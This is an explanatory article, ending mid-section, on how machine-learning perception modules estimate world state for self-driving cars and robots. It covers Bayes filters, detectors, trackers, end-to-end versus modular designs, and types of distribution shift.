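# Machine-learning perception modules that estimate the state of the world, and how they fare under distribution shift

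## What does it mean for a machine to estimate the state of the world?

A perception module is the part of an autonomous machine that turns sensor data into an estimate of what is around it. Driverless cars, drones and warehouse robots all have one in some form. The module takes in camera images, radar returns or laser scans and passes its estimate to a planner, which chooses what the machine does next. Most perception modules today are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled recordings. They can be very accurate on scenes like those in the recordings and much less accurate elsewhere. This drop in accuracy is caused by distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

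Suppose a car on a city street must detect whether a pedestrian is in its lane. The *state* is the set of facts about the world that matter for choosing an action, here whether someone is in the lane, where exactly, and how fast they are moving. The perception module has to infer the state from *observations*. An observation is what the sensors deliver at a given moment, such as one camera image. Some modules output a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over possible states, given all the observations so far. A belief about the lane might assign 0.32 to "pedestrian" and 0.68 to "no pedestrian".

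Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write the chain from world to action in a form that makes the role of errors plain. W is the true world, S the sensing, P the perception and DP the driving policy, their term for the planner:

W̃ = P(S(W)) = W + E

R = DP(W̃) = DP(W + E)

A self-driving car's policy chooses the car's response using only the perceived world, which is the true world plus any perception error. Even a faultless policy can therefore hit a pedestrian whom the perception system has missed or put in the wrong place. The same division between perception and policy appears outside driving. In the modular agent that Yann LeCun sketched in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a separate world model fills in what perception misses.

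Piazzoni and colleagues also tried out the formula. They fitted statistical models of E to the output of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and then had a simulated pedestrian step in front of a simulated car 500 times for each sensor setup. With the errors of camera-only perception, the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2 percent of runs. With the errors of lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), it never did. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar model, but its position estimates were so far off that the policy did not predict a collision. These percentages come from one error model in one simulator, but they show that a planner needs to know where a pedestrian is as well as whether one is there.

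### Why the state stays hidden

Occlusion is the most obvious reason. A parked van, for example, can block the camera's view of a child behind it. nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, sorts objects into four bands by how much of each is visible from the car, from under 40 percent to over 80 percent. In the data from Piazzoni and colleagues, Apollo's detection rate generally rises with visibility.

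Sensors also err on things in plain view. *Probabilistic robotics* (Thrun et al., 2005), a standard textbook, models a range finder's readings as a mixture of four kinds. Most are close to the true distance. Some are too short because something unexpected, often a person, stood in the beam. Some come back at the maximum range because the sensor missed the obstacle, as lasers can with black, light-absorbing surfaces. A few are unexplained. The book plots 10,000 readings from a sonar and 10,000 from a laser in an ordinary office, all at a true distance of about three metres. The sonar frequently failed to register the obstacle, and even the laser occasionally gave a false range.

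Observations can also be ambiguous, because different states can produce the same observation. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) open *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* with the example of a robot in an office building that sometimes sees a T-junction as an L-junction. On a road, a life-size figure on a poster can look much like a person standing still to a camera. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) mentions a fatal crash in which the software classified one pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and kept changing its prediction of the pedestrian's path.

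Sensors cannot measure some parts of the state, such as whether a person at the kerb intends to cross, even when those parts matter a great deal to a self-driving car. Thrun et al. call a state complete if knowing it makes all earlier history unnecessary for predicting the future, and they concede that a complete state for a real robot would have to include the contents of nearby people's brains. Practical systems keep a small selection of variables and treat the effects of the rest as random.

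Estimating the state of the world requires memory. A pedestrian who walked behind a van two seconds ago does not appear in the current image, and a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent choosing actions from its latest observation alone will do the same thing in every place that looks the same.

### The partially observable Markov decision process

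The standard formal description of this predicament is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Researchers in operations research developed it, and Kaelbling and colleagues brought it into artificial intelligence. It has six parts, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O), which reuse some of the letters above with other meanings. For the car, in a very reduced version:

- S is the set of states: a pedestrian is in the lane, or none is.
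- A is the set of actions: keep going, slow down, brake.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. It is hugely negative for driving on with someone in the lane and slightly negative for braking for nobody.
- Ω is the set of observations: the detector fires, or it stays silent.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o once action a has led to state s′. This is the *sensor model*.

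"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. If the agent can read s directly, Ω and O can be dropped, and the model becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, which assumes perfect perception.

Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent into a state estimator, which maintains the belief b, and a policy, which maps b to an action. The split works because a correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the history of actions and observations adds no further information about the current state. A car can therefore discard old frames and keep only b.

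The framework does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most do both. Edging forward past the van, for example, moves the car and also improves its view.

The guarantee also requires a correct model of the world. The policy rates a belief by averaging the reward R over it, and Kaelbling and colleagues remark that the agent then seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the estimator uses a correct model, so its probabilities match how often each state really occurs. That answer does not apply to a car whose sensor model has the wrong error rates.

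### The Bayes filter

The rule for updating a belief is the Bayes filter, and it has two steps. *Prediction* carries the old belief forward through the action, before the new observation comes in:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

*Update* then weighs each possible state by how probable it makes the observation o:

b′(s′) = η · O(s′, a, o) · b̄(s′)

The factor η rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Prediction tends to spread the belief out, because actions have uncertain effects and the world changes on its own. The update tends to concentrate it again.

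An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows how the filter can narrow down a robot's position even when the robot never observes anything distinctive. The robot is in a row of four cells, numbered from west to east. It would recognise the third cell, which is the goal, but the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west, and a robot that runs into the end of the row stays put. The robot begins with probability one third on each ordinary cell. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the belief becomes (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After a second move with the same result, it is (0.10, 0.16, 0, 0.74). A move east from the second cell would most likely have reached the goal, so each failure to see the goal counts against the robot having been in that cell and in favour of it having been in the fourth.

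### One detector, two frames

Now the pedestrian, with round illustrative numbers for clear daylight. Before looking, the car gives a pedestrian in the lane a probability of 0.01. Its detector fires in 95 percent of frames when someone is there (the hit rate) and in 2 percent of frames when nobody is (the false-alarm rate). The detector fires once. The update gives

0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) = 0.0095 / 0.0293 ≈ 0.32

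Out of 10,000 such moments, 100 have a pedestrian, and the detector fires in 95 of those. It also fires by mistake in 198 of the other 9,900. So 95 of the 293 alarms are real, which is a fraction of about 0.32, while many people expect a figure near 0.95.

If the detector fires again in the next frame, and the two frames are independent, 0.32 replaces 0.01 in the formula and the belief rises to about 0.96. Each detection multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, and each frame without a detection multiplies them by 0.05/0.98, or about 0.05. One detection followed by one frame without a detection leaves the belief at about 0.02.

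This calculation left out the prediction step, on the assumption that nobody moves between frames. Suppose a person in the lane leaves it with probability 0.02 before the next frame, and someone steps into an empty lane with probability 0.001. The belief then falls from 0.324 to 0.318 before the second detection, and ends at 0.957 instead of 0.958. The correction is negligible at video rates but grows when the car goes several seconds without a clear view.

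The two rates usually come from running the detector on a test set of labelled images and counting its right and wrong answers. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) uses a table of these counts for a pedestrian classifier as the sensor model for a simulated car. Accepting more missed pedestrians to reduce false alarms makes the car more likely to drive past a real pedestrian, while the opposite trade-off makes it stop more often when nobody is there.

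Rates estimated from a finite test set are uncertain. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) warn that single-number estimates can mislead badly, especially for combinations of state and observation that are rare in the data, and they use confidence intervals instead. If the 0.95 in the example came from 190 hits in 200 images with a pedestrian, and the 0.02 from 4 false alarms in 200 images without one, their method gives 95 percent intervals of about 0.91 to 0.98 for hits and about 0.006 to 0.05 for false alarms. The belief that a pedestrian is present after one detection could then lie anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.64. These ranges assume that the test images resemble the street, and in fog both rates may be different.

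### Why the second frame adds less than it seems to

The 0.96 figure depends on the assumption that the two frames are independent, but consecutive video frames are not. They show nearly the same scene from nearly the same place, a fraction of a second apart. If a shadow or a poster triggered the detector in one frame, it is still there in the next and can trigger it again.

*The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception components, distinguishes position errors caused by rain or snow, which can count as independent from frame to frame, from errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car, which cannot because the surface is the same in every frame. The table shows how dependent errors affect the pedestrian example if a false alarm has some fixed probability of recurring in the next frame and the hit rate stays at 0.95.

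| Evidence | Belief that a pedestrian is in the lane |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| One detection | 0.32 |
| Two detections, independent frames | 0.96 |
| Two detections, false alarms recur with probability 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Two detections, false alarms recur with probability 0.9 | 0.34 |

In the last row the second frame is worth almost nothing.

Real errors can persist for a long time. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) shows a phantom object in the nuScenes dataset that stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead of the car for 39 consecutive frames, or 19 seconds. If errors were independent from frame to frame, with a false-alarm rate of 0.02, the chance of such a run would be around one in 10⁶⁶. In another public dataset, Argoverse 2, a different system failed for about 16 seconds to register a real vehicle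 almost directly ahead. Kaul and colleagues chose both cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such runs are, but either one is enough to rule out independence.

Consecutive misses are more dangerous than scattered ones. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) argue in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that losing an object for one long interval may matter more than the average error over the same period. For example, a detector with a hit rate of 0.95 at ten frames a second misses 50 frames in 100 seconds. These misses do little harm if they are scattered, but if they are consecutive they leave a five-second gap, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres.

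Most systems cover short gaps in detection with a tracker, which stores objects from earlier frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which a car approaches a stopped car. The moving car's tracker drops an object after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the miss rate is 0.05 and frames are independent, the probability of fourteen misses in a row is below one in 10¹⁸. If each miss instead makes the next one 90 percent likely, the probability is about one in 80.

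One way to allow for the dependence is to raise each sensor probability to a power α below 1, so that each reading counts for less. Thrun et al. suggest this for laser scans, where neighbouring beams share their errors and can make a robot overconfident. Applied to video frames with α = ½, two detections would count as one and leave the belief at 0.32, but the system would respond more slowly when the person is real. A more faithful method is to model the persistence itself. Piazzoni and colleagues do this with a Markov chain in which the chance of detecting an object depends on whether the system detected it in the previous frame. Thrun et al. report that Bayes filters are surprisingly robust in practice to violated assumptions, but they advise choosing the state so that whatever it leaves out has close to random effects. A reflective surface that misleads the detector in every frame has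 a systematic effect, so leaving it out of the state goes against this advice.

### What the module passes on

Many perception modules output a *point estimate*, a single answer such as "no pedestrian" or "pedestrian, 14.2 metres ahead", rather than a belief. After one detection in the example, the most probable state is still "no pedestrian", at 0.68. A module that passes on only that state discards the 0.32 probability that someone is in the lane, and the policy needs that number to decide whether to brake. Discarding the probability can also matter when the most probable state is very likely. Thrun et al. describe a robot that reaches a belief of 0.983 that a door is open, and ask the reader to imagine an autopilot with that probability of not crashing.

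The shape of a belief also matters. The Kalman filter, the oldest and still a very common form of the Bayes filter for continuous quantities, represents a belief as a bell curve with one peak. This suits a pedestrian in full view, but a pedestrian who has gone behind a van may come out at either end, and a single bell curve would put its peak in the middle of the van. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same objection with their office robot, whose belief may assign almost all the probability to two places, the north-east corners of the fourth and seventh floors.

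Estimates also differ in form. An *explicit state* is a list of objects. In Piazzoni and colleagues' version, each entry can hold an object's class, position, orientation, dimensions and velocity, and perhaps also its brake lights or an activity such as running. A *learned internal representation* is a large array of numbers that a neural network computes on the way from input to output, and nobody has assigned any entry in it to pedestrians. LeCun proposes using a representation of this kind, in which the network may discard detail that is hard to predict, such as the movement of individual leaves beside the road.

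An object list can only record what its predefined classes and fields cover. If the only classes are "vehicle" and "pedestrian", a mattress on the road has to be mislabeled as one of them or left out. A learned representation has no such predefined classes or fields, but it is much harder to check. Engineers can compare an object list with the ground truth entry by entry and count the missed objects, false detections, wrong labels and wrong positions. To check a learned representation, they have to judge it by how the machine behaves or train another network to decode objects from it.

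## How are perception modules built with machine learning?

In most driving systems the object list comes from a detector, a neural network that turns sensor data into labelled boxes. *BEVFusion*, by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), describes a detector that combines cameras with lidar and has a design simple enough to follow from sensor to state. They trained and tested it on nuScenes, the recordings from Boston and Singapore. The two recording cars each carried six cameras, five radars and a lidar with 32 laser beams (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019, *nuScenes*).

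### From pixels and laser points to one grid

Each camera image first goes through an encoder, a network that replaces pixels with *features*. A feature is a vector of numbers that summarises a small patch of the image. Training determines which patterns the numbers represent. BEVFusion shrinks each image to 256 by 704 pixels, and its encoder turns that into a grid of 32 by 88 features, one for each 8-by-8 block of pixels.

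A feature has a place in the image, but the planner needs a place on the road. The camera gives the direction of a pedestrian and leaves the distance open, since a small figure nearby and a large one further off can fill the same pixels. BEVFusion deals with this by a method that Philion and Fidler (2020) introduced in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*. For each feature c, the network also outputs a probability α_d for every depth d on a fixed list, and it places a scaled copy of the feature at each of those depths:

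c_d = α_d · c

If the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to 14 metres and 0.3 to 14.5 metres, the copies of the feature at those depths have 70 and 30 percent of its strength. If the depth is very uncertain, the feature is spread along the whole line of sight. The network therefore represents uncertainty about distance before it has detected any object. BEVFusion uses 118 depths between 1 and 60 metres, which makes about two million points per frame for six cameras.

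The network uses each camera's mounting position and angle to calculate where those points lie around the car. It then assigns them to a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid with cells about 0.4 metres wide and adds up the features in each cell. This step took more than half a second with earlier software, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about seven metres. Liu and colleagues cut it to 12 milliseconds, mostly by summing the cells in parallel.

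Laser points already have positions in space, but they come in no fixed number or order, while most networks expect a regular grid. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) sorts them into vertical columns. *AFDet* (2020), a detector that uses the same encoder, describes the steps. The encoder assigns each point to a column by its horizontal position and describes it with nine numbers. A small network layer processes every point in the column, and the encoder keeps only the largest value of each output across the column, so the order of the points makes no difference. The encoder then places the resulting vector at the column's position on the map. BEVFusion starts with finer cells, 7.5 centimetres wide, and flattens them vertically later.

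A single lidar scan cannot show how fast objects are moving, so Caesar and colleagues combined ten scans, covering half a second, and tagged each point with its age. This cut the velocity error of a PointPillars detector from 1.21 to 0.30 metres per second and also improved its accuracy.

Both grids now cover the same ground, so BEVFusion joins their features cell by cell. A few more network layers then correct for camera features that were placed in a neighbouring cell because the depth estimate was slightly off. Some earlier designs projected laser points into the image, where points many metres apart in space can end up side by side. Others attached camera features to laser points, which discards most of the image because, with a 32-beam lidar, fewer than 5 percent of the camera features match a point.

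### From the grid to boxes

The last part of the network, the detection head, reads objects off the merged grid. BEVFusion's head follows the pattern of CenterPoint, a lidar detector by Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl (2020), in *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking*. For each class of object it computes a heatmap, with a number between 0 and 1 in every cell. A cell that scores higher than its eight neighbours marks the centre of an object, and the score serves as the detector's confidence. (Whether a score of 0.8 means being right 80 percent of the time is a matter of calibration.)

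At the same cell, CenterPoint outputs the object's position within the cell, its height above ground, the length, width and height of its box, its heading, and its velocity in two directions. It expresses the heading as a sine and a cosine because 359 degrees and 1 degree are nearly the same direction but far apart as numbers. Older detectors compared the scene with box templates aligned to the car's axes, which fitted other vehicles badly whenever the car turned. Replacing templates with centre points raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points on the standard measure.

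### What the network learns from

The training labels come from people. For nuScenes, annotators drew 1.4 million boxes in 40,000 frames, two frames for each second of driving, and gave each box one of 23 classes. They labelled an object only if at least one laser or radar point had hit it, so the "ground truth" leaves out objects that the range sensors missed. The most common class has about 10,000 times as many labels as the rarest.

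To correct a detector's outputs, training must first pair them with labels. CenterPoint pairs them by location. Each labelled object's centre becomes a small bell-shaped bump on a target heatmap, with a peak value of 1, and the cell at that centre is used to predict the object's size, heading and velocity. Template-based detectors instead pair each label with the templates whose overlap with it exceeds a threshold, which engineers have to tune for each class.

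The *loss* is a number that measures how far the outputs are from the targets. For size, heading and the other box properties, CenterPoint uses the absolute difference, counted only at labelled centres. For the heatmap it uses a focal loss, which in its usual form, with target Y and output Ŷ, is

−(1 − Ŷ)² log Ŷ, at a labelled centre

−(1 − Y)⁴ Ŷ² log(1 − Ŷ), everywhere else

The squared factors keep the empty cells, which make up nearly all of the map, from dominating the loss. The average nuScenes frame has 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles, so a single heatmap of 200 by 200 cells would have 27 object centres and roughly 40,000 empty cells. Suppose the network outputs 0.01 for each empty cell, which is fine, and 0.1 for each real centre, which is far too low. Without the squared factors, the empty cells contribute about 402 to the loss and the missed objects about 62, so training would mainly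 lower the already small outputs for empty cells. With the factors, the contributions are about 0.04 and 50.

Training then computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. These values make up the *gradient*, and each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Liu and colleagues train the whole detector at once this way, so an error in a box also changes the weights that estimate depth, and nobody has to label the depths.

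### Mean average precision

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision, or mAP. Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and the detector outputs five boxes. In order of confidence they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. *Precision* is the share of boxes so far that are right, and *recall* is the share of the four pedestrians found so far. After two boxes precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. After four boxes both are 0.75, and recall never gets any higher because the detector misses the last pedestrian altogether. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here

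0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69

A box counts as right in nuScenes if its centre lies within a distance d of a labelled centre, measured on the ground. The benchmark repeats the calculation for d = 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and for each of ten classes, leaves out the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10 percent, and averages:

mAP = (1 / (|C| · |D|)) Σ_c Σ_d AP(c, d)

where C is the set of classes and D the set of distances. Papers multiply the result by 100. The table gives published scores on the nuScenes test set. BEVFormer is a camera-only detector from the same year as BEVFusion, and camera-only detectors have improved since. SARFusion, by Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026), chooses for each object whether to rely on the camera, the lidar or both.

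| Detector | Sensors | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer (2022) | Cameras | 44.5 |
| CenterPoint (2020) | Lidar | 60.3 |
| BEVFusion (2022) | Cameras and lidar | 70.2 |
| SARFusion (2026) | Cameras and lidar | 72.5 |

All of these scores come from data much like the training data. They also don't capture some differences that matter to a planner. Caesar and colleagues compared a lidar detector with a camera detector that had almost the same mAP, 30.5 against 30.4. The camera detector's positions were off by 0.74 metres on average, against 0.52 for the lidar, and its velocities by 1.55 metres per second, against 0.32. So nuScenes also publishes a combined score, half of which comes from mAP and half from the average errors in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes such as sitting or standing. The lidar detector's combined score is 45.3 and the camera detector's is 38.4. Neither mAP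 nor the combined score gives extra weight to a pedestrian directly ahead or to consecutive misses.

### From detections to tracks

A detector retains no information from one frame to the next, or retains it for at most half a second. A tracker links the detections over time. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *3D Multi-Object Tracking*, built a tracker from the Kalman filter (1960) and the Hungarian algorithm (1955). The tracker itself needs no training and ran at 207 frames per second.

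Each track stores a position, a heading, a size, a confidence and a velocity. When a new frame arrives, the tracker moves every track forward by its velocity. It measures how well each predicted box matches each new detection, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the best total match. The tracker discards pairs that are too far apart. For each remaining pair, the Kalman filter takes a weighted average of the prediction and the detection.

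The weights depend on the two variances. Suppose a track predicts that a pedestrian is 30 metres away, with a variance of 4 (a typical error of 2 metres), and the detector measures 27 metres, with a variance of 1. The filter computes

gain = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

new estimate = 30 + 0.8 × (27 − 30) = 27.6 metres

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The estimate moves four fifths of the way from the prediction to the measurement because the measurement is more precise. The new variance is lower than that of either the prediction or the measurement, since each adds information. This is the update step of the Bayes filter for Gaussian beliefs. The prediction step then raises the variance before the next frame to allow for changes in speed.

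In *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving*, Chiu, Prioletti and colleagues (2020) point out that Weng and colleagues set their filter's variances by hand, using one number for all the variables. Suppose fog raises the real variance of the measurement from 1 to 9, but the filter's setting stays at 1. The filter still uses a gain of 0.8 and reports a variance of 0.8, but the true variance of its estimate is 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 9, or about 5.9. If the filter had ignored the measurement, the variance would have stayed at 4.

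Weighted averages also fail when a detector confuses the front of a car with its back, because the average of two opposite headings points sideways. Weng and colleagues fixed this by rotating the track's heading by 180 degrees whenever it differs from the detection's by more than 90 degrees.

A detection that matches no existing track may be a new object or a false alarm. The tracker opens a new track only after matching detections appear in several consecutive frames, which filters out brief false alarms but delays the response to a real person. It also keeps an unmatched track for a few frames before deleting it.

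A good detector makes much of this machinery optional. CenterPoint shifts each detection back by its estimated velocity and links it to the nearest track, without a Kalman filter, and it beat the previous best tracker on nuScenes by 8.8 points on a 100-point scale. Research on filters continues, and *OptiPMB* (2025) belongs to a line of work that estimates the number of objects as well as their positions.

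### Space without names

An *occupancy grid* stores for each cell only the probability that something fills it, so it can record a mattress on the road that a list of vehicles and pedestrians would omit. Robots have used such grids since the 1980s. In the classic version, each cell starts at 0.5, and every scan multiplies the odds that the cell is occupied. If one scan alone would raise a cell to 0.7, three such scans raise it to about 0.93, provided their errors are independent.

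In newer versions, a neural network predicts the whole grid from camera images. Tesla uses such a network. *Tesla Perception Stack & Its Research Lineage*, a third-party tutorial by Deep Data Mining Learning, describes its output as a three-dimensional field of free and occupied space, with classes and sometimes motion attached, and says the network works alongside detectors for particular kinds of object. A planner needs both because a filled cell alone doesn't distinguish a plastic bag from a concrete block or show whether an object is about to move.

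### Encoders that learn without labels

Labelled boxes are expensive, and they teach a detector little about anything outside its classes. Self-supervised training instead gets its targets from the data itself. Meta's DINO models learn by producing matching features for different views of the same picture. *DINOv3* (2025) reports experiments that test how useful these features are by keeping the encoder frozen and training only a small added layer to outline objects or estimate depth. The features seem to help with depth, which is the weak point of the camera branch in BEVFusion. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) finds that a depth estimator built on DINOv3 already judges relative depth better than the Depth Anything models, a leading family of depth estimators.

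V-JEPA 2, another Meta model, does the same for video and is a working version of the kind of representation that LeCun proposed. During training, parts of a video are hidden, and the network predicts their features instead of their pixels. Its designers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). They then added 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings to teach it how actions change the scene. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that robot arms using the model could then grasp and move objects in places where it had never trained. The planner looks for actions whose predicted result comes close to the features of a goal image, and no step in the process uses a list of objects.

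V-JEPA 2 predicts a single future, so its output is a point estimate. The similarly named *VJEPA* (2026) instead trains the model to output a probability distribution over future features, which is closer to a belief.

### Memory inside the network

The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed for games and robots, carry a learned state from frame to frame. In the first three versions it has two parts. A memory h sums up the past, and a random variable z stands for the current situation:

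h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

z_t ~ q(z | h_t, o_t)

Here a is the action and o is the observation. A second network predicts z from h alone, before the observation arrives. Together the two networks imitate the predict and update steps of the Bayes filter, without anyone having to specify T or O. The model is trained to reconstruct observations and rewards from h and z, and to keep the predicted z close to the z computed with the observation. Dreamer can then practise on sequences that the model generates.

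The learned state contains whatever information helped with those training goals. A distant pedestrian takes up few pixels and rarely affects the reward, so leaving the pedestrian out of the state may barely reduce the network's performance in training.

### Policies that never output a state

The most radical design removes the boundary between perception and planning. An end-to-end policy takes in sensor data and outputs steering and braking, or a path to follow. Philion and Fidler built an early partial version, which is the "shoot" step in their paper's title. Their network converts the bird's-eye-view grid into a cost map, adds up the costs along each of 1,000 predefined paths, and selects the path with the lowest total. It learns the costs from recordings of expert driving, and engineers can still inspect the map.

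Newer policies often have no such map. Examples in robotics include vision-language-action models, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands.

Tesla is the best-known advocate of end-to-end training in driving. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, as saying that gradients flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Perception then learns what matters for driving rather than what scores well on a separate metric such as mAP. Elluswamy's examples are whether to drive around a puddle and whether an animal on the road means to cross. Programmers would struggle to define either as a field in an object list. Elluswamy also objects that the usual interface between perception and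 planning is poorly defined and loses information, especially about uncertainty. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Alex Kendall, who runs the British company Wayve, similarly complains that rivals use deep learning for each component but still connect the components by hand.

The pedestrian assigned probability 0.32 shows that the complaint about lost uncertainty is valid. But narrow interfaces cause that loss, so passing on the whole belief would also prevent it.

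### The case for an explicit state

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, argue for keeping perception separate from driving decisions. They are the technology chief and the chief executive of Mobileye, which sells driving systems to carmakers, so they have a commercial interest in the question, as Tesla and Wayve do. They write that the locations of lanes and pedestrians are matters of fact, while deciding how fast to drive past a row of parked cars involves a trade-off between safety and usefulness. They think regulators should have a say in that trade-off, and so need to be able to see it separately. They also want engineers to be able to correct a repeatable mistake immediately without making the car worse elsewhere, which is hard when everything depends on the same weights.

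Their third argument is that each tenfold improvement in the failure rate is harder than the one before. They cite a 2023 demonstration in which Tesla's system failed after roughly an hour. That figure is out of date, since by early 2026, according to Elluswamy, Tesla was running taxis in Austin without a safety driver.

Testing is perhaps the more durable argument for a separate perception module. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* makes this argument using Waymo's system, whose engineers can test the perception module separately on scenes where they know what objects are present. When an end-to-end policy brakes too late, engineers cannot easily tell from the late braking alone whether it missed the pedestrian or misjudged the stopping distance.

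An explicit state is also useful while the car is driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer that checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can override that system. Checking for collisions requires the positions of other objects. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the reason for such a layer is that even the largest AI models still hallucinate.

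### What companies run in 2025 and 2026

The two camps differ less in practice than their marketing suggests. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, and that a system with several modules can qualify. Yoshida reports in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that engineers now call a single network "monolithic" end-to-end AI and a set of smaller networks that train together "modular" end-to-end AI.

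Waymo's system is modular in this sense. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects and also embeddings, the learned feature vectors described above. A second network, trained with Google's Gemini, handles scenes that need more interpretation. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, driving past might seem safe based on the object list alone, but this network can recommend turning around. It is too slow for split-second reactions, which depend on the encoder. A third network, the world decoder, takes the outputs of the other two, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the same layout. During training, gradients pass through all three networks.

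Waymo has accepted part of Tesla's argument. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that Waymo uses embeddings because nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. But he also calls a single network "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Waymo built one, EMMA, as a research prototype and found it expensive to run and poor at locating objects.

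Tesla's system takes in mostly video from eight cameras, a disputed choice. Elluswamy describes the system as one network, but Tesla has built tools that reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from the camera data for its engineers to inspect. Wayve's diagrams show a "safety expert" subsystem next to the main model, which according to Understanding AI probably does a job similar to that of Waymo's encoder. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) combines end-to-end learning with purpose-built components, and GM's *Compound AI* (2026) uses the same name for its own intermediate approach. NVIDIA's Alpamayo, an open model released in January 2026, adds a planning layer to other companies' systems, as Schweiger (2026) reports in *NVIDIA’s Driving Model Poses a Challenge to Mobileye*.

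None of these accounts compares the two designs on the same cars and roads, so they are better evidence of what companies build than of which design is safer. Waymo's mixed design gives the planner embeddings as well as objects, so a correct object list does not show that the embeddings are correct. A more worrying problem is that the objects, which Waymo says help make safety validation possible, come from the same encoder that feeds the planner. If that encoder misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may be missing from both the planner's input and the data used to check the planner.

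## How can the world differ from the training data?

Distribution shift, which the nuScenes scores hardly measure, comes in several kinds that call for different remedies. Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y its correct label, such as "pedestrian". The examples in a dataset follow a joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x) = p(x | y) · p(y)

The standard names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

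### Covariate, label and concept shift

*Covariate shift* changes p(x) but not p(y | x). Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, give the example of a delivery drone whose vision model was trained on daytime images and has to work at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a person in them is the same.

*Label shift* changes p(y) but not p(x | y), as when a pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians. Its hit rate of 0.95 and false-alarm rate of 0.02 stay the same. But if a pedestrian is in the lane 5 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, the belief that one is there should be 0.71 after one detection instead of 0.32. A Bayes filter can correct for this by changing its prior, if someone has measured the new rate.

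*Concept shift* changes p(y | x), so the same input has a different correct output. If a workshop replaces the car's camera with one of twice the focal length, a pedestrian 28 metres away fills as many pixels as one at 14 metres did before. A network that estimates distance from apparent size will then place the pedestrian at half the true distance.

Authors use these terms differently. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use "label shift" to mean that a new class appears. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) counts new classes as concept shift, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls them semantic shift. Two papers on "label shift" may therefore have studied different problems.

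### Where a particular model is competent

Comparing distributions helps predict average error, but a car's software must determine whether its detector is right about the current image. Sinha and colleagues therefore add a second view, which they call functional uncertainty. It concerns one model's *domain of competence*, meaning the inputs on which its predictions are reliable.

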